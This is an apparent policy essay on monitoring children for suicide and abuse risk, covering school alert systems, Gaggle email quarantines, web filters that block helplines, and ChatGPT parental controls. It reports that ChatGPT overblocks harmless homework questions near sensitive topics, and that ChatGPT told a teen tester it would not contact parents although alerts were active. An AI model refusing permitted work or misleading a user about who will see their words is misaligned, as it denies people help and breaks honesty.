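Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The Baltimore Banner quotes the inspector general's finding that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed the text only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

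Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Suppose each has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation in time, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 notice is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one person will still think there is a gun. With three recipients, the chance that all notice is 86%. This difference supports the inspector general's recommendation that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so most recipients did not need to see an image before the reviewers had judged it.

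A cancellation must therefore reach everyone who got the alert and be at least as noticeable as the alert was. A separate text message does this poorly because the alarming image remains on the phone. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app so that they all see alerts in the same format. An app could also mark the original image as cancelled. Anyone likely to call the police should have to confirm that they have seen the cancellation, and a dispatcher who receives a report based on an automated alert should check the alert's current status. In this case, officers were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", which did not indicate that software had made the identification or that staff had rejected it.

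The same problem would arise if a chatbot company alerted a mother before a person had reviewed the flag. If a reviewer dismissed the flag ten minutes later, the company would have to tell her and anyone she had called in the meantime, and it might not know whom she had called.

The district called for more training, which may help, but the design of the alerts made the principal's mistake easy to make. Allen's account shows how large *C* can be when armed officers respond. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen told a local television station, according to ABC17 News. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that the student was now in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

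### What OpenAI and Meta say about emergency services

OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. The company says in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Trained staff assess a flagged conversation first, and the more serious cases get a deeper investigation. For people at risk of self-harm, the document describes offering helplines, encouraging them to contact someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, directing them to seek emergency help. It does not mention calling the police or an ambulance on their behalf.

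In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. A month later, when OpenAI introduced parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager. Its October 2026 help page still leaves it to parents to contact local emergency services if their teenager faces an immediate threat, and warns that its notifications are not real-time monitoring. Families should therefore not assume that OpenAI will send help if a parent misses a notification.

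OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, Constantin reported. The total does not show how many referrals involved teenagers or how many of the people referred posed a real danger. The company plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

Meta already contacts emergency services about suicide risk on Facebook and Instagram. It made 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day. In July 2026 Meta said it was building the ability to do the same for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, if an adult or teenager appeared to be at imminent risk of suicide. In the same announcement, it promised that people would review flagged chats before it alerted parents, but it made no such promise about alerts to emergency services, even though a mistaken police visit does more harm than a mistaken message to a parent. Meta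 did not report how many of the 19,000 referrals led responders to someone in danger, so their accuracy can't be judged from the total.

### What EU law requires

European Union law has two rules about human involvement that might apply to these alerts. Neither governs the American school cases.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

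An emergency is not one of the exceptions. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health information, which a suicide-risk flag may well reveal. To use such data, a company must have explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. According to an explanatory passage in the regulation, such automated decisions should not concern a child.

Whether Article 22 covers an alert depends on who makes the decision and how it affects the child. Showing a helpline almost certainly has too small an effect to be covered. If a reviewer really judges the conversation before a parent is alerted, the decision is not solely automated. An unreviewed alert to a parent is harder to classify because the regulation does not define a "similarly significant" effect. There is a good argument that such an alert qualifies, since it can expose a child's most private thoughts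 to the person with the most power over their daily life. The argument is even stronger for software that sends the police by itself.

Adding a reviewer may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a flag that reviewers almost always approve might itself count as an automated decision. The GDPR's wording may also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on July 1 that a proposal to amend it still had to go through the legislative process, after disagreement delayed a vote due on June 29.

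Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not cover an individual's right to object. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output, so it can be enough to have a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. However, an alert would be difficult to reverse once a parent has received it.

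Most parent alerts are probably outside Article 14, because it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list of these, in Annex III, includes education, but the education entries concern admissions, assessment and cheating in tests, not monitoring for suicide risk. The list also includes software that evaluates emergency calls or dispatches police and ambulances. That entry seems meant for the emergency services' own systems, though a company whose software summoned officers directly might have to explain why it was not covered.

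The duties for systems on that list do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III will now apply from December 2, 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes a provisional deal that set August 2, 2028 as the date for AI used as a safety component in products under separate EU safety laws. A European family that objects to an unreviewed alert today would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

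## When monitoring stops a child from getting help

Software can also withhold an email or block a website before a person has looked, and the child may never find out why no help came. Help-seeking can fail in four ways: software withholds a message to a helper, a filter blocks a helpline's website, a time limit or a ban closes the channel the child is using, or the child keeps quiet because she expects someone to report her. Unlike withheld emails and blocked pages, a child's silence leaves no record that someone could count.

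### Emails that did not reach the teacher

In the spring of 2024, student journalists at Lawrence High School in Kansas tested how Gaggle handled emails to teachers. They found that it blocked students' emails containing words such as "mental health" or "suicide" without notifying the sender, according to The Pitch's *‘Unapologetically loud’* (2024). One of the journalists, Morgan Salisbury, asked people to imagine a student who finally confides in a teacher and then gets no response.

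Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. They allege that when students write to ask for help, particularly about mental health, Gaggle often seizes the messages before they reach teachers, counselors or even parents, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). Above the Law's *Student Sue School For Using AI To Snoop Through Their Emails* (2025) lists ordinary phrases that allegedly triggered this, including "called me a", "very uncomfortable" and "my mental health". A child reporting a bully or an adult's unwanted attention might well use the first two.

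As a test, Natasha Torkzaban, one of the student journalists, emailed the newspaper's faculty adviser that she was worried about her mental health, though she was not. The students allege that the adviser "never received" the email because Gaggle and the district had seized it, according to Kautsch's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but cannot yet show from their own knowledge. Kautsch, a First Amendment lawyer, wonders what interest a district could have in flagging a mental health problem that does not exist. That seems the wrong complaint, since the software could not have distinguished the test from a real request for help. If the allegation is true, a real request in the same words would not have reached the adviser either.

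In April 2024 a district spokeswoman, Julie Boyle, said the district had changed its settings to deal with the blocked emails to teachers. Her statement gives some support to the students' account of their test, though she did not say that any real request had gone missing. The students allege that the problem continued and that Gaggle seized a student's email to his parents as late as April 2025. They also allege that Gaggle, without the district's knowledge, held back emails the district was trying to send to one of them.

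The district denies restricting any speech. It argues in a court filing, quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*, that Gaggle and the product that replaced it "merely flagged and temporarily quarantined" material. It adds that students were free to use Microsoft 365, which the district also provided and did not monitor. Trial is scheduled for January 2027, according to Schneider (2026) in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*.

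The arguments that the quarantine was temporary and that students could use Microsoft 365 instead do little for a child who needs help, whatever a jury decides about free speech. If a reviewer releases Friday evening's email on Monday, the child may have spent the weekend thinking that her teacher read it and ignored it. Microsoft 365 would have helped only a student who already knew that her usual email might not arrive.

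Boyle made a better case for the software when she said that it had allowed administrators to intervene in 31 situations involving potential harm, and that some young people in crisis have no trusted adult they feel comfortable approaching. But these are reasons to flag messages, which a school can do without withholding them.

The delay also depends on the reviewer who has to release the message. The Pitch reports that job postings offered Gaggle's contractors $10 an hour to review at least 250 items an hour, or about one every 14 seconds. A reviewer working at that pace could quickly release an email about a psychology essay but would need longer for a rambling email from a frightened child.

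### Filters that block the helper's website

Almost every American school filters the web, largely because the Children's Internet Protection Act, passed in 2000, denies federal internet subsidies to schools that do not block obscene images. Filtering companies sort websites into categories, and each district chooses which categories to block and can add its own keywords. The law has no penalty for blocking too much, so a cautious administrator has little reason to block less.

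The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) examined records from 16 districts in 11 states. In Missouri's Rockwood district, a teacher had put up a poster for The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for LGBTQ young people. The district's filter blocked the organization's website for the middle schoolers who saw the poster. The filtering company had categorized sites like this as "human sexuality", a category Rockwood blocked. The district later unblocked the site for high schoolers after individual requests. Rockwood's chief information officer said staff ask whether a site has an educational purpose. That question makes sense for a game but not for a crisis line, whose purpose isn't to teach.

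A district in Katy, Texas, also blocked The Trevor Project. A student, Cameron Samuels, challenged the block on the whole category with help from the ACLU of Texas, a civil liberties group, and the school board unblocked it for high schoolers. When a mother of two younger children asked the board to unblock The Trevor Project in elementary schools, it refused.

Keyword filters can also keep children from finding help. WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* analyzed nearly 13.6 million blocking records from Albuquerque, New Mexico. In May 2023 the district's GoGuardian filter blocked an eighth grader's search for "suicide prevention". A teenager who searches for suicide on Instagram sees sources of help instead of results, but this student got nothing useful. A second filter, Blocksi, blocked news articles at least 90 times because its list contained the word "assault",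 a rule that could also block pages for victims of sexual assault.

It is hard to find out who is responsible for a particular block. GoGuardian and Blocksi both say the district is responsible. WIRED found that more than 57% of blocks by Blocksi came from keywords or websites that a district employee had added. Teachers could also switch off the internet for a class, and parents could use an app to set their own restrictions on the school laptop outside school hours. A child who finds a page blocked at home may not know who blocked it.

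A student who finds a page blocked could ask someone to unblock it, but several Albuquerque students told WIRED they would not feel comfortable doing so. Ten of the 16 districts The Markup examined gave students no way to appeal a block, three let them ask through a teacher, and three accepted appeals from students. Even a good appeal process is a poor remedy for a suicidal 13-year-old, who would have to tell a school official which website she wants and then wait.

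These investigations show that filters block help sites, but not how many children fail to get help as a result. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) explains that the records do not identify which type of user tried to open a site. Officials in two districts said their filters blocked some health and anti-bullying sites only for guests on the network. The sample is also not typical, because reporters began with the districts that had banned the most books. The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Is More Pervasive than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports a later survey in which about 70% of students and teachers said filters get in the way of assignments. That suggests overblocking is common, but the question was about schoolwork rather than access to help.

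Chatbots also overblock. Ersoz and colleagues tested ChatGPT's parental controls and found that the chatbot commonly refused harmless educational questions near sensitive topics, such as anatomy homework, especially when the questions contained certain keywords. They did not test requests for help, but a child asking whether what happened to her was abuse would need some of the same words and could be refused too.

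### Quiet hours and closed accounts

If the 14-year-old's quiet hours have begun by 11:40, she cannot use ChatGPT, even in a crisis. Quiet hours are off by default, but once a parent turns them on, the teenager cannot change them.

She does seem able to unlink her account from her mother's. That would end her mother's control over the settings and probably let her use ChatGPT again, but it would also stop all safety notifications, including the alert that might have woken her mother.

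How much this matters depends on what other help she can reach. Parents have good reasons to want a 14-year-old asleep at that hour, and a chatbot is no substitute for a counselor. She can still phone a helpline during quiet hours if she has a phone and knows the number. But a teenager who already talks to ChatGPT about her worst moments may turn to it first, and quiet hours then block the chat where she would have seen that number.

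A ban can also cut a child off from help, and for longer. When OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence, the notice to the parent may include support resources, but the company does not promise the teenager anything similar. Anthropic disables Claude accounts that appear to belong to someone under 18, so a 16-year-old who mentions tenth grade while describing suicidal thoughts could lose the account partway through asking for help.

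OpenAI already has a schedule milder than quiet hours. During "study hours", new conversations start in a mode meant for learning, but the teenager can still use ChatGPT. Quiet hours could still allow access to a screen with crisis contacts, and the page that tells a teenager their account is closed could list those contacts too.

### Children who say nothing

Many young people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, even when no software is monitoring them. *Characterizing Silence* cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts, and 27% of those who had attempted suicide, had not told anyone. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% of young people with suicidal thoughts who had a mental health professional had kept those thoughts from that professional.

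Fear of being reported is one of several reasons a child may not seek help. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* describes earlier research in which adolescents worried that their parents would find out or they would end up in a hospital. It also lists reasons that perfect privacy would not remove: shame, fear of being judged, doubts that treatment works, and the belief that the thoughts would go away.

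Interviews show how fear of exposure can keep young people from being open or seeking help. *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, a 2026 study, found that teenagers who did not know what doctors must tell parents answered screening questionnaires less openly. Some said they would be more honest with their parents out of the room. For *Seen but not heard*, also from 2026, researchers interviewed young people referred to mental health services over suicidality. Some had avoided seeking help or confiding in anyone because they feared their parents would find out. One did not want to burden a mother who was having trouble with her husband. All of these young people had eventually reached a service, so the study could not include those whom the same fear kept from reaching one.

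*A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, reports that worries about privacy make adolescents reluctant to seek care and may lead them to go without it. But even a brief conversation about confidentiality appears to make them more willing to talk. In one study the review cites, most adolescents had never had that conversation with their mental health provider.

All this evidence is about doctors and therapists. Software that reports to a parent or principal probably has a similar effect, but its size could be quite different. A child may forget that the software is there, or may find it easier to type something than to say it to a doctor's face. According to research cited by O'Daffer and colleagues, most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring to detect risks of harm, while students' attitudes are mixed.

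A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel out the benefit of monitoring. Suppose 22% of the 50 teenagers in acute danger in the base-rate example, or 11, would tell nobody. If the software flags 90% of these and reviewers pass on 95% of the flags, an adult learns about roughly nine of them. The other 39 of the 50 would have told someone without monitoring. If monitoring makes about one in four of those 39 keep quiet, both in person and online, as many teenagers go unnoticed because of monitoring as are found through it.

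This calculation favors the software because it assumes that all 11 silent teenagers type something revealing on a monitored account. If only half do, the break-even point falls to about one in eight. The calculation also treats an alert as equal to a conversation the child chose to have. A friend the child confides in may help less than a parent who gets an alert, but a trusted counselor may help much more.

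### Deliver first, review at the same time

A school can review a message without withholding it. Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools, describes how its software does this for self-harm in *Introducing Lightspeed Alert's New Email Quarantine Feature*. The software holds emails that seem to involve bullying, explicit material, violence, drugs or weapons before anyone receives them, but emails associated with self-harm go through immediately and still trigger an alert.

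This is an improvement, but it works only if the classifier picks the right category. An email that reads "he hit me again" describes violence, so the classifier could mistake it for harmful content and quarantine it, as it could with other reports of abuse.

It would be safer to decide whether to quarantine a message based on who will receive it. Lightspeed Systems describes the purpose of quarantine as keeping harmful emails from reaching students. A counselor does not need that protection. So a student's message to a teacher, counselor, parent or helpline should always go through, even if the classifier flags it, while the system can hold an unknown adult's message to a student until a reviewer has checked it. Under this rule, Gaggle would still have stopped the Michigan man's emails to the 11-year-old.

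If a student sends a teacher a threat, the teacher is better off seeing it, and the flag still goes to a reviewer. If an email contains a sexual image of a child, the software can hold the image and deliver the text, since the school should not pass the image around. A teacher may also be the person harming the student, which is a good reason to keep reviewing messages after delivery and to send any alert to someone else.

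If the software withholds a message, it should notify the sender at once and show another way to reach a person. That would have changed the Lawrence students' test, because a student who knows her email has not arrived can walk to the teacher's classroom.

### Helpers that nobody can block

Mobile phones already have a protected route to help. Anyone can call the emergency number from a locked phone, and American carriers must put through 911 calls even from a phone with no service plan. The phone's owner, the parent who pays for it and the carrier don't get to decide whether these calls go through.

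A similar rule for software would need a maintained list of helplines, crisis chats and child-protection services that no district category, added keyword, teacher's control or parent's app would block. The Markup found that districts often make exceptions for websites one at a time. With a shared list, a child wouldn't have to be the one to discover that a site is blocked. Someone would also have to test the list regularly, because a crisis chat may run on a different web address from the charity's main page, and a filter could open the page but block the chat.

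The hard part is deciding which services belong on the list. Nobody is likely to object to a national suicide line, but the Katy school board was unwilling to give elementary students access to The Trevor Project. If each school board ran its own list, the same disagreement would recur across districts. A national body could instead require each service to employ trained responders, follow child-protection rules and have a way to reach emergency services. If people still disputed an organization's other material, the list could include only its pages for contacting a responder.

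A child who calls a helpline also needs the call kept out of logs that a parent can read. Under rules based on the Safe Connections Act of 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission requires phone companies to omit calls and texts to hotlines for domestic violence and similar abuse from the logs that customers can see. Germany keeps calls to registered anonymous counseling lines off itemized phone bills, and its telecommunications regulator maintains the register. These rules cover phone records but not the browsing history in a school's dashboard or a parent's monitoring app, which may show when a child visited the same helpline's website.

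Product designers can easily undo this protection accidentally. Ersoz and colleagues recommend that parents get summaries of the harmless questions ChatGPT refused, so that they can adjust the controls. That would be useful if the refused question was about anatomy homework. But if the child asked "is it abuse if my dad does this", the summary could put the child in danger, so summaries would have to leave out requests for help.

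### A way to reach a person

A child in crisis should not have to work out which channels are open. A school laptop, a chatbot and the screen that appears during quiet hours could all display the same "I need help now" button, which would connect her to a person, perhaps a counselor during the day and a helpline worker at night.

The button also needs to show her what will happen next. Brief explanations of confidentiality seem to make young people more willing to talk, so two or three sentences could explain who will read her message, what they must report, and whether her parents will hear about it. These sentences have to be accurate, because if a school promises secrecy and then calls home, the child will probably not contact it again.

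Suppose the 14-year-old emails her counselor at 11:40 on Monday night: "he hit me again and i can't go on like this. can i see you tomorrow". In a badly designed system, the classifier scores the email highest for violence, so an exemption for self-harm does not apply. The software holds the email, but her account shows it as sent. She searches for an abuse helpline, and a keyword rule blocks the results. She tries ChatGPT, but it is blocked because her quiet hours began at ten. On Tuesday morning the counselor passes her in the hallway and says only hello. The girl decides that the counselor has read the email and does not want to get involved. A reviewer releases the email that afternoon, after she has gone home.

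Every part of that system worked as configured. In a better design, the email reaches the counselor's inbox at 11:40, and the girl gets an automatic reply saying that the counselor will see it at 7:30 and that she can talk to someone now. The button opens a helpline chat, while the rest of the web filter and her quiet hours stay in force. A responder asks whether she is safe tonight, and the chat doesn't appear in any log her family can open. Meanwhile, a reviewer reads the flagged email, notices that the danger may be at home, and phones the school's on-call counselor instead of the house. The counselor she emailed finds her before first period.

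The better design still depends on people being available to respond. If the helpline has a long queue or nobody is on call, the girl may wait as long as before. But she would at least know she was waiting, and could try someone else.

### Won't children misuse it?

Some students will misuse emergency access. A bored student may open a crisis chat during algebra, and another may send the counselor a joke at midnight. The more serious worry is that teenagers will use emergency access to escape every other restriction. If typing "I want to die" switched off quiet hours, many teenagers who were safe would type it just to get around them. Parents would stop using the setting, and reviewers would have more false flags to read.

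The emergency route should therefore only connect the child to a helper. It should not restore ChatGPT, open social media or lift the filter for the rest of the web. Similarly, the emergency button on a locked phone lets anyone call the police but not read the owner's messages. With this limit, teenagers have little incentive to misuse the help button, because it only gets them a conversation with a trained adult.

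Misuse would still take up some of the helpers' time. If 30 students a week pressed the button for fun and each press took two minutes to handle, a counselor would lose an hour a week. The school could warn students who did this repeatedly, but punishing a first mistake would teach others that pressing the button is risky. Some students will press it only to find out whether it works. The Lawrence journalists discovered through a similar test that emails were not reaching teachers.

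## What parents may control, and when a parent should not be told

A child can press a help button to reach a counselor without asking her parents, but they still control much of the software she uses. "Parental override" can refer to at least four powers: changing what the software restricts, choosing which alerts to receive, reading what the child wrote, and cancelling an emergency response. A parent may have a good claim to some of these powers but not others.

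### Four separate powers

Parents have a good claim to change restrictions. A mother knows whether her daughter is short of sleep, while the company knows little more than the girl's age and may only have guessed that. Most mistakes parents make with these settings are easy to undo. The main objection is that a restriction can cut a child off from help, which a controlling parent may want. That is a reason to prevent parents from blocking the route to a helper, but they can still set a bedtime. There should also be a limit on how far parents can loosen restrictions. OpenAI may let a parent turn off a filter for sensitive content, for example for a 17-year-old writing about a war, but the account keeps its other protections for teenagers.

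The right choice of alerts also varies between families. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that in one of the most effective treatments for adolescent eating disorders, therapists coach parents to help restore the child's weight. An alert about purging would clearly be useful to those parents. Other parents might ask to hear about every sad sentence, which would bring more false alarms and leave the child little privacy. Turning alerts off may leave the company with no adult to tell, so it could ask the parent to name someone else first.

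Reading the child's words would help most when an alert is ambiguous. If a 14-year-old typed "i can't go on like this" right after a chemistry problem, her mother would see that nothing was wrong. But the chat may also contain a friend's secret, a question about sex or a complaint about her mother, who can't unread it. A description of the concern is usually enough for a parent to start a talk with the child. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI's alerts to include the time and more detail, since parents find it hard to act on an undated warning. Quoting the child is easier to justify when a detail could save her life, such as the name of the pills she has taken.

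Parents' claim to control is weakest when they want to cancel an emergency response. A parent on the phone may be mistaken, embarrassed or dangerous, and the person who takes the call can't easily tell. But parents sometimes know something decisive or can check on the child themselves, as the parents in Neosho could have done before officers woke the family. A dispatcher or clinician should therefore listen to the parent's objection and then decide. They might send a crisis worker instead of the police if the parent is sitting with the child and agrees to stay. If the child has threatened other people, those people's safety is also at stake, and a parent has no right to waive it.

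### How ChatGPT divides the powers

| Power | Linked parent | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Change restrictions | Can change a list of settings | Can see the settings but not change them |
| Choose alerts | Can choose email, text or push notifications; OpenAI describes no choice of topics | Can stop all alerts by unlinking |
| Read the teenager's conversations | No access through parental controls | Full access |
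| Cancel an emergency response | OpenAI describes no such control | OpenAI describes no such control |

The settings cover quiet hours and features such as voice, image generation and memory. Parents have also been able to refuse all alerts, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

In practice, the settings don't fully determine what parents can see or control. A parent who picks up an unlocked phone can read the conversations even if OpenAI's settings don't share them. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager can get around quiet hours by changing the time zone on her device.

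A teenager can also misunderstand who will find out what she writes. In September 2026, ChatGPT told one of the institute's testers that it would not contact parents, although the tester was using a 16-year-old's account that was linked to a parent's and had notifications on. That may be literally true, since OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send an alert. But a teenager would probably take it as a promise that her parents won't hear about the conversation.

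### When a child unlinks because home is unsafe

OpenAI has a good reason to tell parents when a teenager unlinks the accounts. Otherwise, a parent might rely for months on alerts that had stopped, and a teenager planning suicide could turn the alerts off without anyone knowing.

The notice may be dangerous for a girl whose father hits her. If she stays linked to his account, OpenAI may tell him that she is suicidal. If she unlinks, OpenAI tells him that too, and he may demand to know what she is hiding. She may decide it is safest to stop writing about her situation, and then no adult gets an alert. A teenager has to accept the invitation to link, so in principle she could have refused, but a father who pays for her phone can insist.

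If her mother is safe, the girl could send her an invitation before her father asks. Once the girl is linked to her father, she has to unlink from him before she can link to her mother, and he gets the notice when she unlinks.

A company could make it safer for a teenager to unlink from a parent's account. When she chose to unlink, the company could show her a helpline and ask privately whether anyone at home might hurt her. A reviewer could then read her answer before the company notified the parent. The company would have to hold every unlinking notice for the same time, perhaps a day, so that a delay did not reveal an accusation. The drawback is that parents in safe families would believe their alerts still worked until the notice arrived.

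California's new chatbot law may leave little room for such a delay. The June version of the bill, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), required companies to give a parent "prompt notice" if a child changed or disabled a parental control. The Youth AI Safety Institute has proposed that OpenAI either require every teenager to link or create some form of notification or path to help for those who are unlinked. A path to help would be useful to this girl, but compulsory linking would keep her linked to her father unless she could choose another adult.

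### What parents and experts want to hear about

Even when home is safe, parents and specialists disagree about how much a parent should be told. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people in the United States for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*. They began with five pilot interviews with experts in developmental psychology, then interviewed eight parents and 13 more experts, four of whom completed only part of the study. Participants in the main study read four excerpts from conversations that young people had donated from Character.ai, a platform for talking to AI characters. They then discussed what worried them and what the company should do about it.

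Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts looked for repetition and escalation. Many parents wanted alerts about suicide, sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. According to the researchers, one wanted to hear about "even the most minor conversation". Some imagined settings that would let each family choose its own alert threshold or how much detail the logs show. Another parent suggested weekly summaries.

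The experts would mostly save alerts for crises such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. In less serious cases they preferred to offer the child a hotline, a chat with a professional, or encouragement to talk to an adult. They disagreed about what counts as a crisis. One thought that any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in a counseling session. Another would respond to a passing mention with a hotline number and tell the parents only if a pattern emerged.

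Parents and experts both wanted an alert to explain the concern and suggest how to raise it with the child, and neither group wanted a raw transcript. Such alerts would tell parents more than ChatGPT's do without handing over the conversation. The disagreement about thresholds is harder to resolve, because experts may know more about what makes teenagers stop talking, while a parent may know that her own son never jokes about death.

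The study can't show which view is more common because the participants were a small, self-selected group from an online recruitment site, and the researchers counted parents who were also experts as experts. They also interviewed no teenagers. The results support letting families adjust alerts about lesser risks, with the teenager able to see the settings, but not letting a parent's preferences decide what happens when that parent may be the danger.

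### When the child says a parent is the abuser

The girl might add, "if you tell my dad he'll kill me". Many teenagers would mean only that he would be angry, but some would mean it literally. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested a similar case with an invented 14-year-old, Amara, who lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would "def kill me" if ChatGPT contacted him. No alert reached the linked parent, but none of the institute's new accounts produced an alert, so this is not evidence that OpenAI makes an exception for abuse.

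The easiest way to learn what the girl means is to ask her what she thinks would happen if her father found out. Similarly, one expert in the study by Yu and colleagues wanted chatbots to invite a child who mentions being hurt to say what happened. ChatGPT may now be less likely to ask. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 13% of ChatGPT's responses to crisis prompts contained a question after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, compared with virtually all before. A reviewer may therefore have only the original remark to judge from.

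A remark cannot prove abuse, and a company should not need proof to decide whom to call. Under HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, a doctor can decline to treat a parent as the child's representative if the doctor reasonably believes the parent has abused or may endanger the child, and judges that involving the parent is not in the child's best interest. The law does not apply to an ordinary chatbot conversation, but a company could adopt the same test.

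How likely the abuse must be depends on who else could help. Suppose, with invented numbers as before, that telling a safe parent prevents 2,000 units of harm and telling an abusive one causes 2,000. If *q* is the probability that the parent is abusive, telling the parent prevents on average

2,000(1 − *q*) − 2,000*q* = 2,000 − 4,000*q*.

Suppose a counselor can respond just as quickly and would prevent 1,500 in either case. The company should then call the counselor instead of the parent whenever *q* is above 12.5%. If the only alternative is to tell nobody, it should tell the parent unless *q* is above 50%. Having another adult available therefore lets a company act on a doubtful accusation and still get the child help.

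| Option | Who could check the claim | Cost if the claim is false | Main weakness if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an adult named in advance | The adult may know the family but can't investigate | Someone outside the home learns a private matter, and a safe parent hears late | The adult may side with the parent |
| Tell a school counselor | The counselor can talk to the child and her teachers | An uncomfortable conversation, and perhaps an official report | Few counselors work at night |
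| Tell a child-protection agency | Investigators can interview the family and check records | The agency investigates an innocent family | Help may come too late for a suicidal child |
| Connect the child to a helpline | A responder can question the child but not check her answers | A responder's time, while a safe parent does not know | The child has to be willing to talk |
| Wait while a reviewer looks for signs of abuse | The reviewer can compare the claim with earlier messages | A suicidal child waits longer for a parent's help | Earlier messages may not mention the abuse |

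If a girl can name a trusted adult in advance, she can choose her aunt without accusing anyone. ChatGPT's trusted contacts work this way, but users must be at least 18, or 19 in Korea. If OpenAI opened the feature to teenagers, a man grooming a child online could persuade her to name him. Requiring a parent's approval would make that harder but would let an abusive father reject the aunt. A school or doctor could confirm who the aunt is instead. The aunt would also have to agree to the role and know what to do if OpenAI contacted her at midnight.

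School monitoring companies can more easily involve a counselor, because their alerts normally go to the school first. A chatbot company may not know which school the girl attends. The counselor can't promise her secrecy, since American school counselors must report suspected abuse. Parents also have a federal right to see most of their child's education records, so a father might later read a written alert that the counselor had decided not to tell him about.

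A child-protection agency is the only option with legal authority to investigate, so it can best verify the claim, but involving it also does the most harm if the claim is false. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted that ChatGPT was not bound by the mandatory reporting rules that apply to human therapists. Legislators could extend a similar duty to chatbot companies. The duty could begin only when a trained reviewer reasonably suspected abuse, to avoid sending agencies too many false alarms.

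Showing a helpline does the least harm if the claim is false, so the company can show one immediately while it considers the other options. A short delay also does little harm. In the earlier example, each hour of waiting did 200 units of harm to a child in danger, so a ten-minute check does about 33. Telling an abusive parent does 2,000 units of harm, so the check is worthwhile if it prevents one such alert in about 60 cases. Leaving the girl's message until morning would be much harder to justify.

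These options work better together. The girl could see a helpline at once while a reviewer spent ten minutes reading her earlier messages. If her fear seemed real, a professional on call could speak to her and decide which adult to tell. If she had already taken pills, the company should call an ambulance immediately and pass on what she said about her father so that someone could speak to her alone. Her father would probably learn about the ambulance, but he would not be the only adult responsible for her safety.

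Some teenagers will lie about abuse to keep an alert from their parents. The lie would gain them little if it changed only who heard about the danger, since a counselor or helpline worker would still get involved. But it could seriously harm an innocent father, so if there is time, a professional should talk to the teenager before anyone contacts an agency, unless the law already requires a report.

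### What OpenAI discloses about exceptions

OpenAI's help page on parental controls mentions no exception for an abusive parent and no way for a teenager to choose someone else to receive an alert. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says OpenAI will share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager, but an abusive parent would still receive the alert. OpenAI has also considered calling the police only when it can't reach a parent. That wouldn't help either, because an abusive parent may well answer the phone.

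OpenAI may give its reviewers unpublished instructions about abuse. It has some reason to keep the details private, since a list of phrases that stop an alert would soon circulate among teenagers. But it could still disclose whether an exception exists, who decides, and whom the company contacts instead of the parent. A teenager who is afraid of her father needs to know this before she decides what to write.

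### A child's right to confidential help

Legal and ethical rules give parents a large role but not a right to know everything. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents have the primary responsibility for raising a child, and their guidance should fit the child's "evolving capacities", or growing ability to make her own decisions. The UN children's rights committee applied this to technology in its General comment No. 25. It said parents' monitoring should be proportionate and suited to the child's capacities, and warned that careless monitoring may keep a child from reaching a helpline. The comment is nonbinding guidance, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

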